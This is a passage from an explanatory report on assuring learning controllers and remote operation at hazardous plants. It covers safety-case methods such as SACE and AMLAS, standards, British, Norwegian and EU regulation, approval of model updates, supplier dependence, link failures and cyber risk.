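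A limiter also has to act before the pressure is nearly dangerous, because a column goes on heating after its steam valve closes. TR 5469 describes more sophisticated limiters, called barrier functions, which use a mathematical model of the process to work out whether the plant can still return to safety. They tend to be cautious. They also shift much of the burden of proof from the controller to the model, which may suit a well-understood column but not a biological process at a waterworks.

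A harmful order may also fall inside perfectly sensible limits, like the coagulant dose that was within its permitted range but far too low for the muddy water. If one dangerous order in five is of this kind, the limiter never catches it:

0.2 + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.28 a year

Even a perfect limiter would leave 0.2 a year, so beyond a certain point money is better spent on an independent trip that measures the result, such as level or cloudiness.

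Engineers could tighten the limits, but then the limiter would intervene constantly. TR 5469 notes that a controller held too tightly imitates its limiter, which defeats the purpose of having the controller. Each intervention may also hand the operator a column that has already drifted from normal operation. After a few weeks, somebody will suggest widening the limits. Whoever can agree to that holds the fourth power, which is to change operating limits, and the safety case should name them.

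### York's two methods

The University of York has published two methods for collecting the reasons behind such a design. SACE deals with the whole autonomous system and AMLAS with the part that learns. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) split the claim that a system is safe in two: it is safe in the conditions its designers planned for, and it stays safe outside them. Suppose that the Malaysian refinery wanted a learning controller to adjust the steam on column C-1. The eight stages would go roughly like this:

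1. **Operating context.** The team writes down the pressures, feeds and weather in which the controller may act alone. The guidance gives the example of an office robot whose designers list "walls" but forget that its laser sensor cannot see glass ones. For C-1, "rain" may need a rate and a temperature.
2. **Hazardous scenarios.** The team takes each decision and compares what is true, what the controller believes and what it does.
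3. **Safe operating concept.** The team writes rules that make those scenarios tolerable, such as never adding steam while the pressure is climbing quickly.
4. **Safety requirements.** It divides the rules among the sensors, the learned model, the limiter and the valve.
5. **Design.** It justifies the design at each level of detail.
6. **Hazardous failures.** It looks for dangers that the design has created, such as a gauge that the controller and the limiter share.
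7. **Operation outside the context.** It shows that the system notices when conditions are no longer the planned ones, and what happens next.
8. **Verification.** It tests the system and explains why the tests deserve trust.

For a loss of cooling water, the second stage might produce this table:

| Cooling water | What the controller believes | What it does to the steam | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
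| Lost | Lost | Cuts it | Slower rise in pressure, though two other reboilers still add heat |
| Lost | Lost | Leaves it on | Dangerous |
| Lost | Flowing | Leaves it on | Dangerous |
| Flowing | Lost | Cuts it | Upset column, and an operator with extra work |
| Flowing | Flowing | Leaves it on | Normal |

Both dangerous rows have the same result but need different remedies. A second flow meter would help if the controller fails to detect that the water has gone, but not if it detects the loss and carries on.

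SACE leaves the learned model to the older method, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Suppose that part of C-1's controller predicts the pressure five minutes ahead. AMLAS has six stages:

1. **Scope.** The team decides which of the system's safety requirements depend on the prediction.
2. **Requirements.** It turns them into something measurable, such as an error below 0.2 bar even with one sensor out of service.
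3. **Data.** It shows that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Records from an identical column in a cooler country might fail on relevance.
4. **Training.** It records why it chose this type of model, and tests the model as it develops.
5. **Verification.** It tests the finished model on data that the developers have not seen.
6. **Deployment.** It checks that the model still meets the requirements with real sensors and delays, and plans for its errors.

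At the end of each stage, the team fills in a template for that part of the argument. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's page *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* calls the process peer-reviewed and validated. The Centre, a York group, also maintains the method.

A pressure prediction suits AMLAS because anyone can check it five minutes later. A valve movement is much harder to judge, since the column might have run as well or better with a different one. Most of the examples in AMLAS involve recognising things, such as pedestrians. TR 5469 also notes that it is difficult to build a reliable test for reinforcement learning, the kind of learning used at Yokkaichi. In 2025 a York team proposed an adaptation, AMLAS-RL, but there has been little time to test it on industrial plants.

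SACE also has gaps, most of which Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge. It takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, though companies and regulators often disagree about it. It covers work before the system enters service, so it helps little with slow changes in the plant afterwards. Its examples are robots, cars and insulin pumps, and a hot column cannot simply stop the way a car in trouble can often pull over. Nobody can prove that the list of scenarios in the second stage is complete.

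Templates might also encourage the kind of paperwork that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod safety case, although they do make it obvious when a box is empty. Cost could be a bigger obstacle. The Hazards Forum recorded that participants at the workshop HSE hosted asked whether smaller industries had the skills to write and maintain such a case, and whether the regulator should step in. A small-town waterworks would probably have to buy the case from the controller's supplier, which has an interest in finding the controller safe.

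### What the international standards allow

York's guidance is voluntary. A company that wants to follow recognised good practice will look to the standards bodies, which have been slower. TR 5469 gives information and sets no requirements. It sorts uses of AI by how close they come to a safety function, and the examples here apply its levels to C-1:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example on C-1 |
|---|---|---|
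| A | Works inside a safety system | Decides when to trip the steam, or checks the trip's sensor for faults |
| B | Helps people develop a safety system | Helps engineers write the trip's program |
| C | Sits outside the safety system but can affect it | Adjusts the steam, and so changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Cannot affect the safety system | Forecasts next month's energy bill |

It also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. They leave gaps for class II that extra methods can fill. For class III, nobody yet knows an adequate set of methods. A deep neural network is more likely to fall into class II or III than class I.

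The steam controller on C-1 looks like level C, because a bad controller would send the pressure to the trip point more often. At level C, TR 5469 envisages only systems that have finished learning before they enter service, and it leaves learning in service to level D. A controller that kept learning, as the Alberta researchers' prediction system did at a drinking-water plant, would therefore have to be so separate from the safety systems that it could not increase the demands on them. Few controllers that move real valves could meet that condition.

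The boundary between classes II and III is important and depends on judgement. A company that wants to use a neural network has a strong incentive to decide that its extra tests fill the gaps. An independent assessor could disagree, but TR 5469 sets no pass mark that either could cite.

Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, should be firmer. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, describes the first part as requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. According to ISO/IEC, the third part, a set of examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026.

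The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. Voting on its first part closed on 13 November, and IEC (2026) lists a clarification on AI among the changes to that part. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers class I software, and class II software if the company also meets TS 22440. It does not cover class III software, although a company could still assign a safety integrity level to the hardware that runs it. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. If TS 22440 is not ready by then, companies with class II software will have to wait for the remaining requirements.

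These standards mostly concern AI used in safety functions. For a controller at level C, the old instruction to keep control and protection separate is still more useful.

### British law has no separate test for AI

HSE holds that the goal-setting Act of 1974 applies to AI as it does to any other technology. A company whose use of AI affects safety must assess the risks, including cyber attack, and meet the ALARP test. HSE hopes that AI risk will eventually be managed "in the same way as any other risk".

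An inspector can therefore act without new legislation from Parliament. But ALARP normally begins with recognised good practice, and there is hardly any for learning controllers. A company cannot be sure that it has done enough, and an inspector who thinks it hasn't will struggle to point to a benchmark. HSE plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27.

One of its scientists has tried adapting the familiar methods. In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, Chambers (2025) applied them to an imaginary driverless vehicle in a factory and stressed that the work is not HSE policy. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a plant piece by piece with guide words such as "more", "less" and "none". Chambers added words including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". On C-1, the team would use "drift" to ask what happens as the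 condenser slowly gets dirty and the controller compensates.

Chambers also scored possible failures for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplied the scores. The results show a known weakness of this method:

Vehicle cannot decide on a route: 7 × 4 × 6 = 168

Attacker deceives the sensors: 10 × 2 × 8 = 160

The routing fault, which mainly causes delays and erratic movement, ranks above an attack that might stop the vehicle from detecting a real obstacle. A team working down the list in order would deal with the less severe failure first.

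Chambers's version of layer of protection analysis is more instructive. In it, a navigation error happens 0.1 times a year, and a collision follows only if four safeguards all fail: the AI's own fault detector (a 1 in 10 chance), a remote operator (1 in 10), a separate laser-based system (1 in 100) and an emergency stop button that somebody has to press (1 in 10).

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million a year

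If every safeguard counts as independent, the vehicle easily meets the target of 1 in 100,000. But Chambers notes that the fault detector may share the main AI's blind spots if both learned from similar data. If the detector is not counted, the vehicle only just passes. If the remote operator and the person at the button also rely on the same warning, only one of them should count, and the rate rises to 1 in 10,000, ten times the target. Chambers concludes that safeguards in such systems cannot be assumed to be independent, and presents the approach as a first step suited to simple systems.

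HSE has also examined how AI interacts with process safety at major-hazard sites, with support from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The study is probably Safe Artificial Intelligence for High Hazard Environments, a project on AISI's list of grants run by HSE's research centre and a partner, Emlyn Square. HSE's summary describes the subject but gives no findings.

Nuclear regulators have tried regulatory sandboxes, in which a company and its regulators discuss a proposed use of AI before anyone has to make a formal decision. ONR, the Environment Agency and HSE have worked together on one for nuclear sites. David Smeatham, ONR's head of innovation, told the Hazards Forum workshop that ONR uses sandboxes to agree on benchmarks for granting permission when a technology is nearly ready but no regulatory framework exists.

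This should help companies learn earlier which arguments ONR will reject. But regulators who have helped shape an argument may find it harder to turn down. Publishing the benchmarks would reduce that risk, since other companies and critics could then judge them.

### A case for column C-1

Here is a short safety case for C-1's invented steam controller, now in its fourth version. Everything in it is made up except the pressures, which are the refinery's.

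- **Top claim:** C-1 is safe enough to run at up to 18.3 bar with version 4 of the learning controller adjusting its steam, the present equipment and a board operator on duty.
  - **Claim A:** In its planned conditions, the controller rarely gives a dangerous order.
    - Evidence: tests on data the developers had not seen, 300 simulated cooling failures, and six months in which operators reviewed its advice before acting on it.
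  - **Claim B:** The limiter blocks at least nine in ten of the dangerous orders that remain.
    - Evidence: the calculation behind each limit, and tests in which staff deliberately send it bad orders.
  - **Claim C:** When conditions leave the planned range, ordinary control takes over and the operator can cope.
    - Evidence: handover tests, and timed drills with operators who have not run the column by hand for months.
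  - **Claim D:** The steam trip, the operator's isolation switch and the relief valves all work whatever the controller does.
    - Evidence: wiring diagrams, separate sensors, proof tests, and a check that the controller cannot change a trip setting.
  - **Claim E:** Nobody can replace version 4 without a new assessment.
    - Evidence: the change procedure and a log of every version installed.

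A reviewer should test the links between the claims. If the engineers calculated the limits with the same simulator used to train the controller, an error in the simulator would weaken both Claim A and Claim B. Claim C is probably the weakest, given what Bainbridge wrote about operators who have stopped practising. Claim D is the strongest because its evidence is of the ordinary kind and doesn't depend on the AI, so the case should still hold if the reviewer rejects Claim A entirely. The refinery would then have to redo its layer of protection analysis with a pessimistic failure rate for the controller, and might find that it needs a better trip.

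### Who approves version 5

Version 4 will eventually perform worse as the column ages, and the engineers will want to replace it. The existing rules on changing a plant cover that replacement, though none of the rules in the table mentions AI models.

| Site | Who must approve an update |
|---|---|
| British chemical site with a safety report | The company, which first reviews the report if the change could significantly affect major hazards |
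| British offshore installation | The company, and also the regulator if the change is material |
| British nuclear site | The company, under a procedure that grades changes by their importance to safety, and ONR where it requires its own agreement |
| American chemical site | Whoever the employer's written change procedure authorises |

In most cases a manager or engineer at the company decides whether to approve an update, and the regulator sees only the larger changes. The supplier and the board operator cannot approve an update unless the company's procedure gives them that authority.

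The American rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. A new valve of the same model qualifies. Nobody can show that version 5 does, because nobody wrote a full specification of version 4's behaviour, though a supplier might argue that having the same inputs, outputs and purpose is enough. The safer reading is that every retrained model is a change. The employer then has to consider the change's technical basis and its effect on safety, and inform and train the operators before the model goes live.

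If the engineers retrained the model each month, a full review of every update would be expensive, and they might put off an update that the column needed. Reviewing only material updates, however, could let a series of smaller ones add up to a controller the regulator has never considered. Comparing each new version with the one in the accepted safety case, as well as with its predecessor, would expose the cumulative change.

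American law on medical devices has offered a compromise since 2022. Manufacturers can agree with the regulator in advance on a plan for certain future changes, then make those changes without a new application. A plan for C-1 might allow retraining on the column's own recent data, provided the limits and tests stayed the same and a named engineer signed off the results. A new sensor, another valve or a wider limit would still need full review.

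## When the controller, its supplier or the network is off-site, 2017 to 2026

A named engineer can approve each new version of a controller only if nobody else can change it first. Once the controller runs on a supplier's computers, or its operator works in another city, preventing such changes depends on contracts and network connections as well as the company's own procedures.

Norway's offshore oil and gas industry shows the effect of distance alone most clearly, because people, not AI, run its onshore control rooms.

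### Two platforms move their controls ashore

In November 2017 Statoil, now Equinor, opened a control room in Bergen for Valemon, a gas platform about 160 kilometres away (Equinor, *Norway's first platform to be remotely-operated from land*, 2017). Gjertsen's *Remote operation of Valemon* (2016) had set out the plan. Crews would be on board for two weeks in every six. Two operators ashore would run the platform day and night, with more than 150 cameras to replace the person who normally walks round the equipment. Staff offshore, on the neighbouring Kvitebjørn platform, would approve Valemon's work permits and manage its emergencies.

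The platform kept its own control room. Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, recorded in 2015 that Statoil would staff it whenever people were on board.

Ivar Aasen, an oil platform run by Aker BP, was a harder test because it always has a crew. AOG Digital's *Offshore Platforms Controlled from Land* reported that about 70 people worked there, four of them control room operators. In 2019 the company moved control to its offices in Trondheim. Aker BP's *Ivar Aasen now operated from Trondheim* says the control room monitors the plant, handles ships and helicopters arriving within 500 metres, and helps activate work permits. Part of the fifth power, to authorise work, therefore moved ashore, while the workers holding the permits stayed on the platform.

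Aker BP moved control ashore gradually. At first the shore room had control by day and the platform took it back at night, until every shift had taken a turn. The former control room operators became field operators on the platform. They were to spend periods in Trondheim to stay in practice so they could take over if the link failed. New shore operators would train on the platform and then return for a week three or four times a year.

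### The missing switch in Trondheim

Havtil's *Rapport etter tilsyn med kontrollromløysinga for Ivar Aasen* (2018), an audit shortly before the move, found one breach of the regulations. Under Havtil's *§ 33 Emergency shutdown system*, operators in the manned control centre must be able to make the platform safe by hand without relying on the programmable parts of the shutdown system. If the software fails, a simple circuit should still close the valves. Ivar Aasen had this function in the control room on board, but Aker BP did not plan to install it in Trondheim, so the operators monitoring the platform from there would not have been able to stop it this way.

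According to the audit, Aker BP's project report also left out a finding from the company's own survey, that 40% to 50% of a control room operator's communication was face to face. The report left out communication with the drilling contractor as well. A video link can replace some face-to-face conversations, but probably not the remarks a field operator makes while passing the control room door.

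Aker BP had told the project team to make shore control as safe as before and to improve health, safety and the environment. The team concluded that shore control could be as safe if the company dealt with the risks identified, but found no improvement in the short term. The regulator approved the move that November.

Later audits suggest that the backup on board gets too little practice. Havtil's *Samordnet tilsyn med Aker BP vedrørende kommunikasjonssystemer på Ivar Aasen* (2021) praised the close cooperation between platform and shore, but found that the communications specialists had no part in planning emergency training. An Equinor centre on shore watches for ships near the platform, and Ivar Aasen's local control room has to take over if that centre fails. Havtil (2024) found that operators without a maritime education had little training for this. It thought an online course was not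 enough.

Equinor went further at Martin Linge, which began production in 2021 under the control of a room in Stavanger. Equinor's *Martin Linge on stream* (2021) called it the first Norwegian platform to start up from shore. The regulator later found nine breaches there, which Petro.no's *Fant alvorlige brudd på regelverket på Martin Linge* lists. Three of them concern powers that are easy to overlook from a distance:

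- the overview of which safety functions somebody had blocked
- the handling of software between shore and platform
- safety-critical sensors that were not locked against remote changes, without adequate measures to compensate

An operator who does not know that a colleague has blocked a gas detector is in much the same position as the men who restarted pump A on Piper Alpha.

At Valemon, Havtil (2026) found five breaches, including poor monitoring of the control room's alarm systems and a fire-water system that responded too slowly. By then the onshore control room also helped control wind turbines that supply other oil fields. The slow fire-water response has little to do with distance, and platforms with control rooms on board fail audits too, so the number of breaches can't show whether shore control is more dangerous. The subjects of the breaches do show which systems and practices to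 examine.

### Eighteen hundred sequences

Aker BP's Yggdrasil development will go much further. It has three new installations, two of them normally unstaffed. The company wants the third, Hugin A, to run without a crew for four weeks in every six after its first few years. A shore control room, eventually with two operators, will normally run the field, though Hugin A's staff will also be able to monitor it.

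To make that possible, engineers have identified about 1,800 automated sequences, mostly for work on wells. An operator starts a sequence and the control system carries out the steps. Engineers write each step, so these are not learning controllers. But Aker BP's *Demonstrated the Future of Oil and Gas Operations* describes a long-term ambition of highly autonomous operation, in which data is shared with suppliers' experts and AI agents.

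Havtil (2026) audited the project in May and found that Aker BP had set no written criteria for developing, testing and using the sequences. Staff had tried individual sequences in a simulator, but nobody had tested how operators cope when several run at once. A 2025 workload study had already identified a risk of conflicting tasks and high mental demands, even assuming that all the new digital tools would work. An earlier review had recommended a new assessment of the control room, which Aker BP planned to carry out after the platforms were in operation.

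Elected safety representatives had also played little formal part in the recent digital work. Some were on the project as users of the equipment, but users are there to comment on a screen, whereas a safety representative can ask whether two people are enough. The regulator deserves credit for raising all this before start-up, but by then Aker BP had built the room and decided how to staff it.

### Who commands when something burns

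In Norway's petroleum industry, the operating company leads the emergency response and any evacuation until the public authorities take over coordination, according to guidelines from the national rescue service (Hovedredningssentralen, *Retningslinjer for samarbeid ved fare- og ulykkessituasjoner i petroleumsvirksomheten*, 2021). The rescue service may step in when it sees fit, and always does so if a platform sends a distress call and its manager leaves.

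Companies decide the remaining details. Ivar Aasen has an emergency team on board with support from land, while Valemon's plan relied on Kvitebjørn. In both cases the person operating the valves and the person leading the emergency response may be on different sites, so they need to agree beforehand who orders a shutdown and who is only informed of it. Gulf Oil and Gas' *Equinor* (2024) reported that an audit at another Equinor platform, Statfjord B, where shore staff help to manage drilling, found a breach over "responsibilities and authorities".

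A shore control room has a large advantage in a platform fire because the fire can't reach it. Operators in Aberdeen would have survived the explosion that wrecked Piper Alpha's control room. They could have told the neighbouring platforms to stop pumping if they had the authority and their information didn't travel through cables under the burning deck.

### When the link fails

Staff or equipment at the plant must be able to detect when the off-site link fails. The two ends usually exchange a short signal about once a second, and after a set number of missed signals the local equipment operates without the link. Without this check, the operator's screen can keep showing the last readings received, and the operator may mistake a pressure reading that has stopped updating for a steady pressure.

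Most companies install two routes. Suppose that each is out of service for 0.1% of the time, or about 8.8 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are out for:

0.001 × 0.001 × 8,760 hours = about 32 seconds a year

If a twentieth of the lost time has a shared cause, such as one power supply or one careless excavator, the total is much worse:

0.05 × 8.8 hours = about 26 minutes a year

The Valemon platform is designed to shut down automatically if it loses contact with the shore. The wells and pipelines close, and valves divide the gas into isolated sections. That is a good safe state for a platform with nobody on it. With a crew on board, lighting, fire water and a way to call for help also have to keep working, and a crew that can run the plant may prefer to keep it running.

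A chemical reactor may become more dangerous if everything stops. Take an invented one that runs at 80°C while a pump slowly feeds in an ingredient. When the link fails, the vessel already holds enough unreacted ingredient to heat it by another 60°C if the cooling stops. At 120°C the contents start to decompose violently. Closing the feed valve isn't enough, because 80 plus 60 is 140. The cooling and stirring have to continue until the remaining ingredient could add no more than 40°C. If half of it reacts every 30 minutes, that takes:

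60 × 0.5^(t ÷ 30) = 40, so t = about 18 minutes

The safe state is therefore one with the feed closed and the cooling and stirring on. It needs a local controller and at least 18 minutes of local power, preferably an hour or two.

A waterworks needs yet another answer. Suppose an off-site controller has set the chlorine dose at 1.2 milligrams per litre and the water uses up 0.6, leaving a residual of 0.6, above the 0.5 in Ontario's old guideline. The link fails, the pump keeps dosing at 1.2, and rain increases the amount the water uses from 0.6 to 1.0. The residual falls to 0.2 and the water is no longer properly disinfected.

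A fixed fallback dose of 2.0 would be better than holding the last dose. It leaves a residual of at least 0.5 as long as the water uses up no more than 1.5, and it never exceeds the American limit of 4. Some customers would complain about the taste. If the residual still fell too low, a local meter could stop the plant and leave the town on stored water.

| Plant | What happens when the link fails | Safe state |
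|---|---|---|
| Gas platform with nobody on board | Automatic shutdown | Wells and pipelines closed, gas held in isolated sections |
| Platform with a trained crew | The crew takes control | Running under local control, or shut down with emergency services working |
| Chemical reactor | Feed closes, local control takes over | Cooling and stirring on until little unreacted ingredient remains |
| Waterworks with storage | Local control uses a fixed fallback dose | Supplying disinfected water, or stopped with enough in the tank |
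| Waterworks without storage | The same, and an operator sets out | Supplying disinfected water, with a boil-water warning if the dose is in doubt |

These plans fail if the event that cuts the link also disables the fallback. Yggdrasil will get both its electricity and its instructions from shore, and Havtil warned that losing either could directly affect the ability to make the platforms safe. At a refinery, a power cut could stop the cooling-water pumps and the network together, just when column C-1 needs its operator.

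### A supplier who can change the model

So far the off-site party has been the plant's own company. An AI supplier has other customers, other legal obligations and a product to update. If the controller runs on the supplier's computers or needs a licence from the supplier, the supplier can do three things to it.

The supplier can update the model and may regard this as maintenance, even though an update may change how the plant runs, just as a new operating limit would. An update can also reach every customer at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, with no attacker involved. A plant can protect itself by refusing automatic updates and keeping the last version it tested, though it may then miss a repair it needs.

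The supplier can also restrict the model, for instance by limiting how often a customer can use it or which requests it will answer. Such restrictions are hard to test for because a controller could work normally for months and then reach a usage limit during an upset, when it needs many more calculations than usual.

Finally, the supplier can withdraw the model. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other office services to Nayara Energy, which runs a large refinery in western India, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the company. Nayara went to court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The refinery didn't depend on email to control its valves, so the episode was a commercial problem. Had a learning controller been supplied on the same terms, the operators would have had to take back control of the valves at a time someone else chose, which they could have done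 safely only if they had kept in practice.

| | Shore control room in Norway | Supplier that hosts the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Shore operators can, and so can people on board | Can end the AI's service, which stops the plant only if it has no other way to run |
| Restart | From shore, or from the platform if it has taken control | Decides whether the AI returns |
| Bypass a protection | Possible from shore, so both ends need to see what is blocked | Only with access to the protection system |
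| Change operating limits | Shore staff can change software, under the company's procedures | Any update may do so in effect |
| Authorise work | Shared with the shore for Ivar Aasen, assigned to a neighbouring platform for Valemon | No, unless the model issues permits |

The company that operates the site is still the legal duty holder and must show that the site is safe, whoever trained the model. If it said that the supplier had changed the model overnight, it would be admitting that it had lost control of a hazard. A sensible contract would therefore require the supplier to give notice of any change, provide a frozen version, warn the company long before withdrawing the model, and let it run a copy on site. A large refiner can demand those terms, but a small-town waterworks may have to accept whatever the supplier offers. In that case, it should use the AI only for jobs that it could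 do without the AI at a day's notice.

Suppliers are acquiring some liability of their own. A new EU directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software, and harm caused by updates that the manufacturer controls. It lets injured people claim compensation, but doesn't make the supplier responsible for running the plant.

### What the EU AI Act requires

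The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 regulates AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. Refineries, chemical works and mines are not on that list, although AI built into some of their equipment, such as pressure vessels, may come under the Act's separate rules for regulated products.

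The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. A controller that sets the chlorine dose seems to qualify on the second ground. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components as protecting infrastructure without being necessary for it to function, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. A supplier could argue that the controller isn't a safety component, because a waterworks can't function without dosing. That would be perverse, because the rules would cover AI that monitors water pressure but not the AI with the most influence over the water.

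The supplier of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can understand its limits, notice problems, ignore or override its output, and stop it safely. The Act also mentions the tendency to trust a machine too much. The company using the AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The requirement for authority is relevant to Yokkaichi, where operators telephoned to ask whether they might switch the AI off. The duty does not require these people to be on site.

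Those obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products the date is now 2 August 2028.

Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, regard human oversight as too narrow a goal. Oversight depends on training, staffing, responsibilities and system design, so appointing an overseer achieves little without these. The Yggdrasil audit supports this view, since two operators with full authority over the field could still be too busy to use that authority.

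### Attackers use the same link

An attacker who breaks into a remote connection can do whatever that connection allows. In 2017 attackers reached the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and planted software that could have interfered with it. The plant tripped, apparently because of a mistake in the attackers' software, and investigators then discovered the intrusion. The physical key that should have prevented changes to the controllers had reportedly been left in the position that allowed them. Nobody was hurt.

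The invented safety case for C-1 would survive a useless learning controller, but not an attacker who could also change the trip.

In December 2025 cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain and several other countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. They advised companies to keep people responsible for safety decisions and not to leave them to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They also preferred arrangements in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no permanent connection back in. This works well for monitoring and advice but rules out the remote control of valves, so a company that wants the savings from off-site control has to accept a riskier connection.

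AI that can write and test software could also make such attacks easier. Plant designers therefore can't safely assume that only a government would have the skill and patience to try one, which strengthens the case for relief valves and hard-wired trips that no message can alter.

### Where should the authority sit?

The argument for keeping authority on site is that local staff receive information nobody thought to put on a screen, can act when the link is down or compromised, and will be hurt if they are wrong. It does not depend on their being better engineers. Nearly half of the communication at Ivar Aasen was face to face. Queensland's mining law keeps authority on site by leaving direction to people at the mine. But being on site does not guarantee that staff will understand what is happening or have the nerve to act, as Three Mile Island and the platforms neighbouring Piper Alpha showed,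 and it keeps people close to equipment that may kill them.

Others would give the authority to stop the plant to the people most competent to use it, even if they are off-site. A shore room can have specialists next door, and its operators remain safe and able to think during a fire on the platform. BHP's controllers in Perth stopped a runaway train that nobody near the track could have caught. Distance also adds almost no delay, since a signal crosses 200 kilometres in about a thousandth of a second. An operator in another city could press C-1's isolation switch as quickly as one in the refinery. But competence includes knowing the particular plant, and operators who work elsewhere gradually lose that knowledge. Aker BP's offshore trips and staff exchanges are a serious answer to the problem, but a company might cut this expense after a few years without incidents.

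The remaining position is that the need for a local operator should depend on the hazard. There is little reason to insist on one at a plant that can stop safely without help and has nobody on it, but much more if the plant needs continued cooling or has people working inside. American rules for self-reliant reactors and unattended waterworks already follow this reasoning, as did the plan for the Valemon platform, whose control room would be staffed only while a crew was on board.

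This seems the best of the three, provided companies apply it to each power and each job rather than once to the whole plant. When two technicians land on an unstaffed platform to open a pump, the platform's hazards change completely. Someone who can see the pump should then have to agree before anyone ashore starts it, however well qualified the person ashore is.

The weakness of this position is that the company that would save money by moving the operators usually prepares the analysis that classifies the hazard. Aker BP built its onshore control room before it had written criteria for the sequences that are supposed to make two operators enough. A regulator applying this position seriously would ask for the analysis first, and would want to see the link cut without warning while the people who are supposed to take over are busy with something else.
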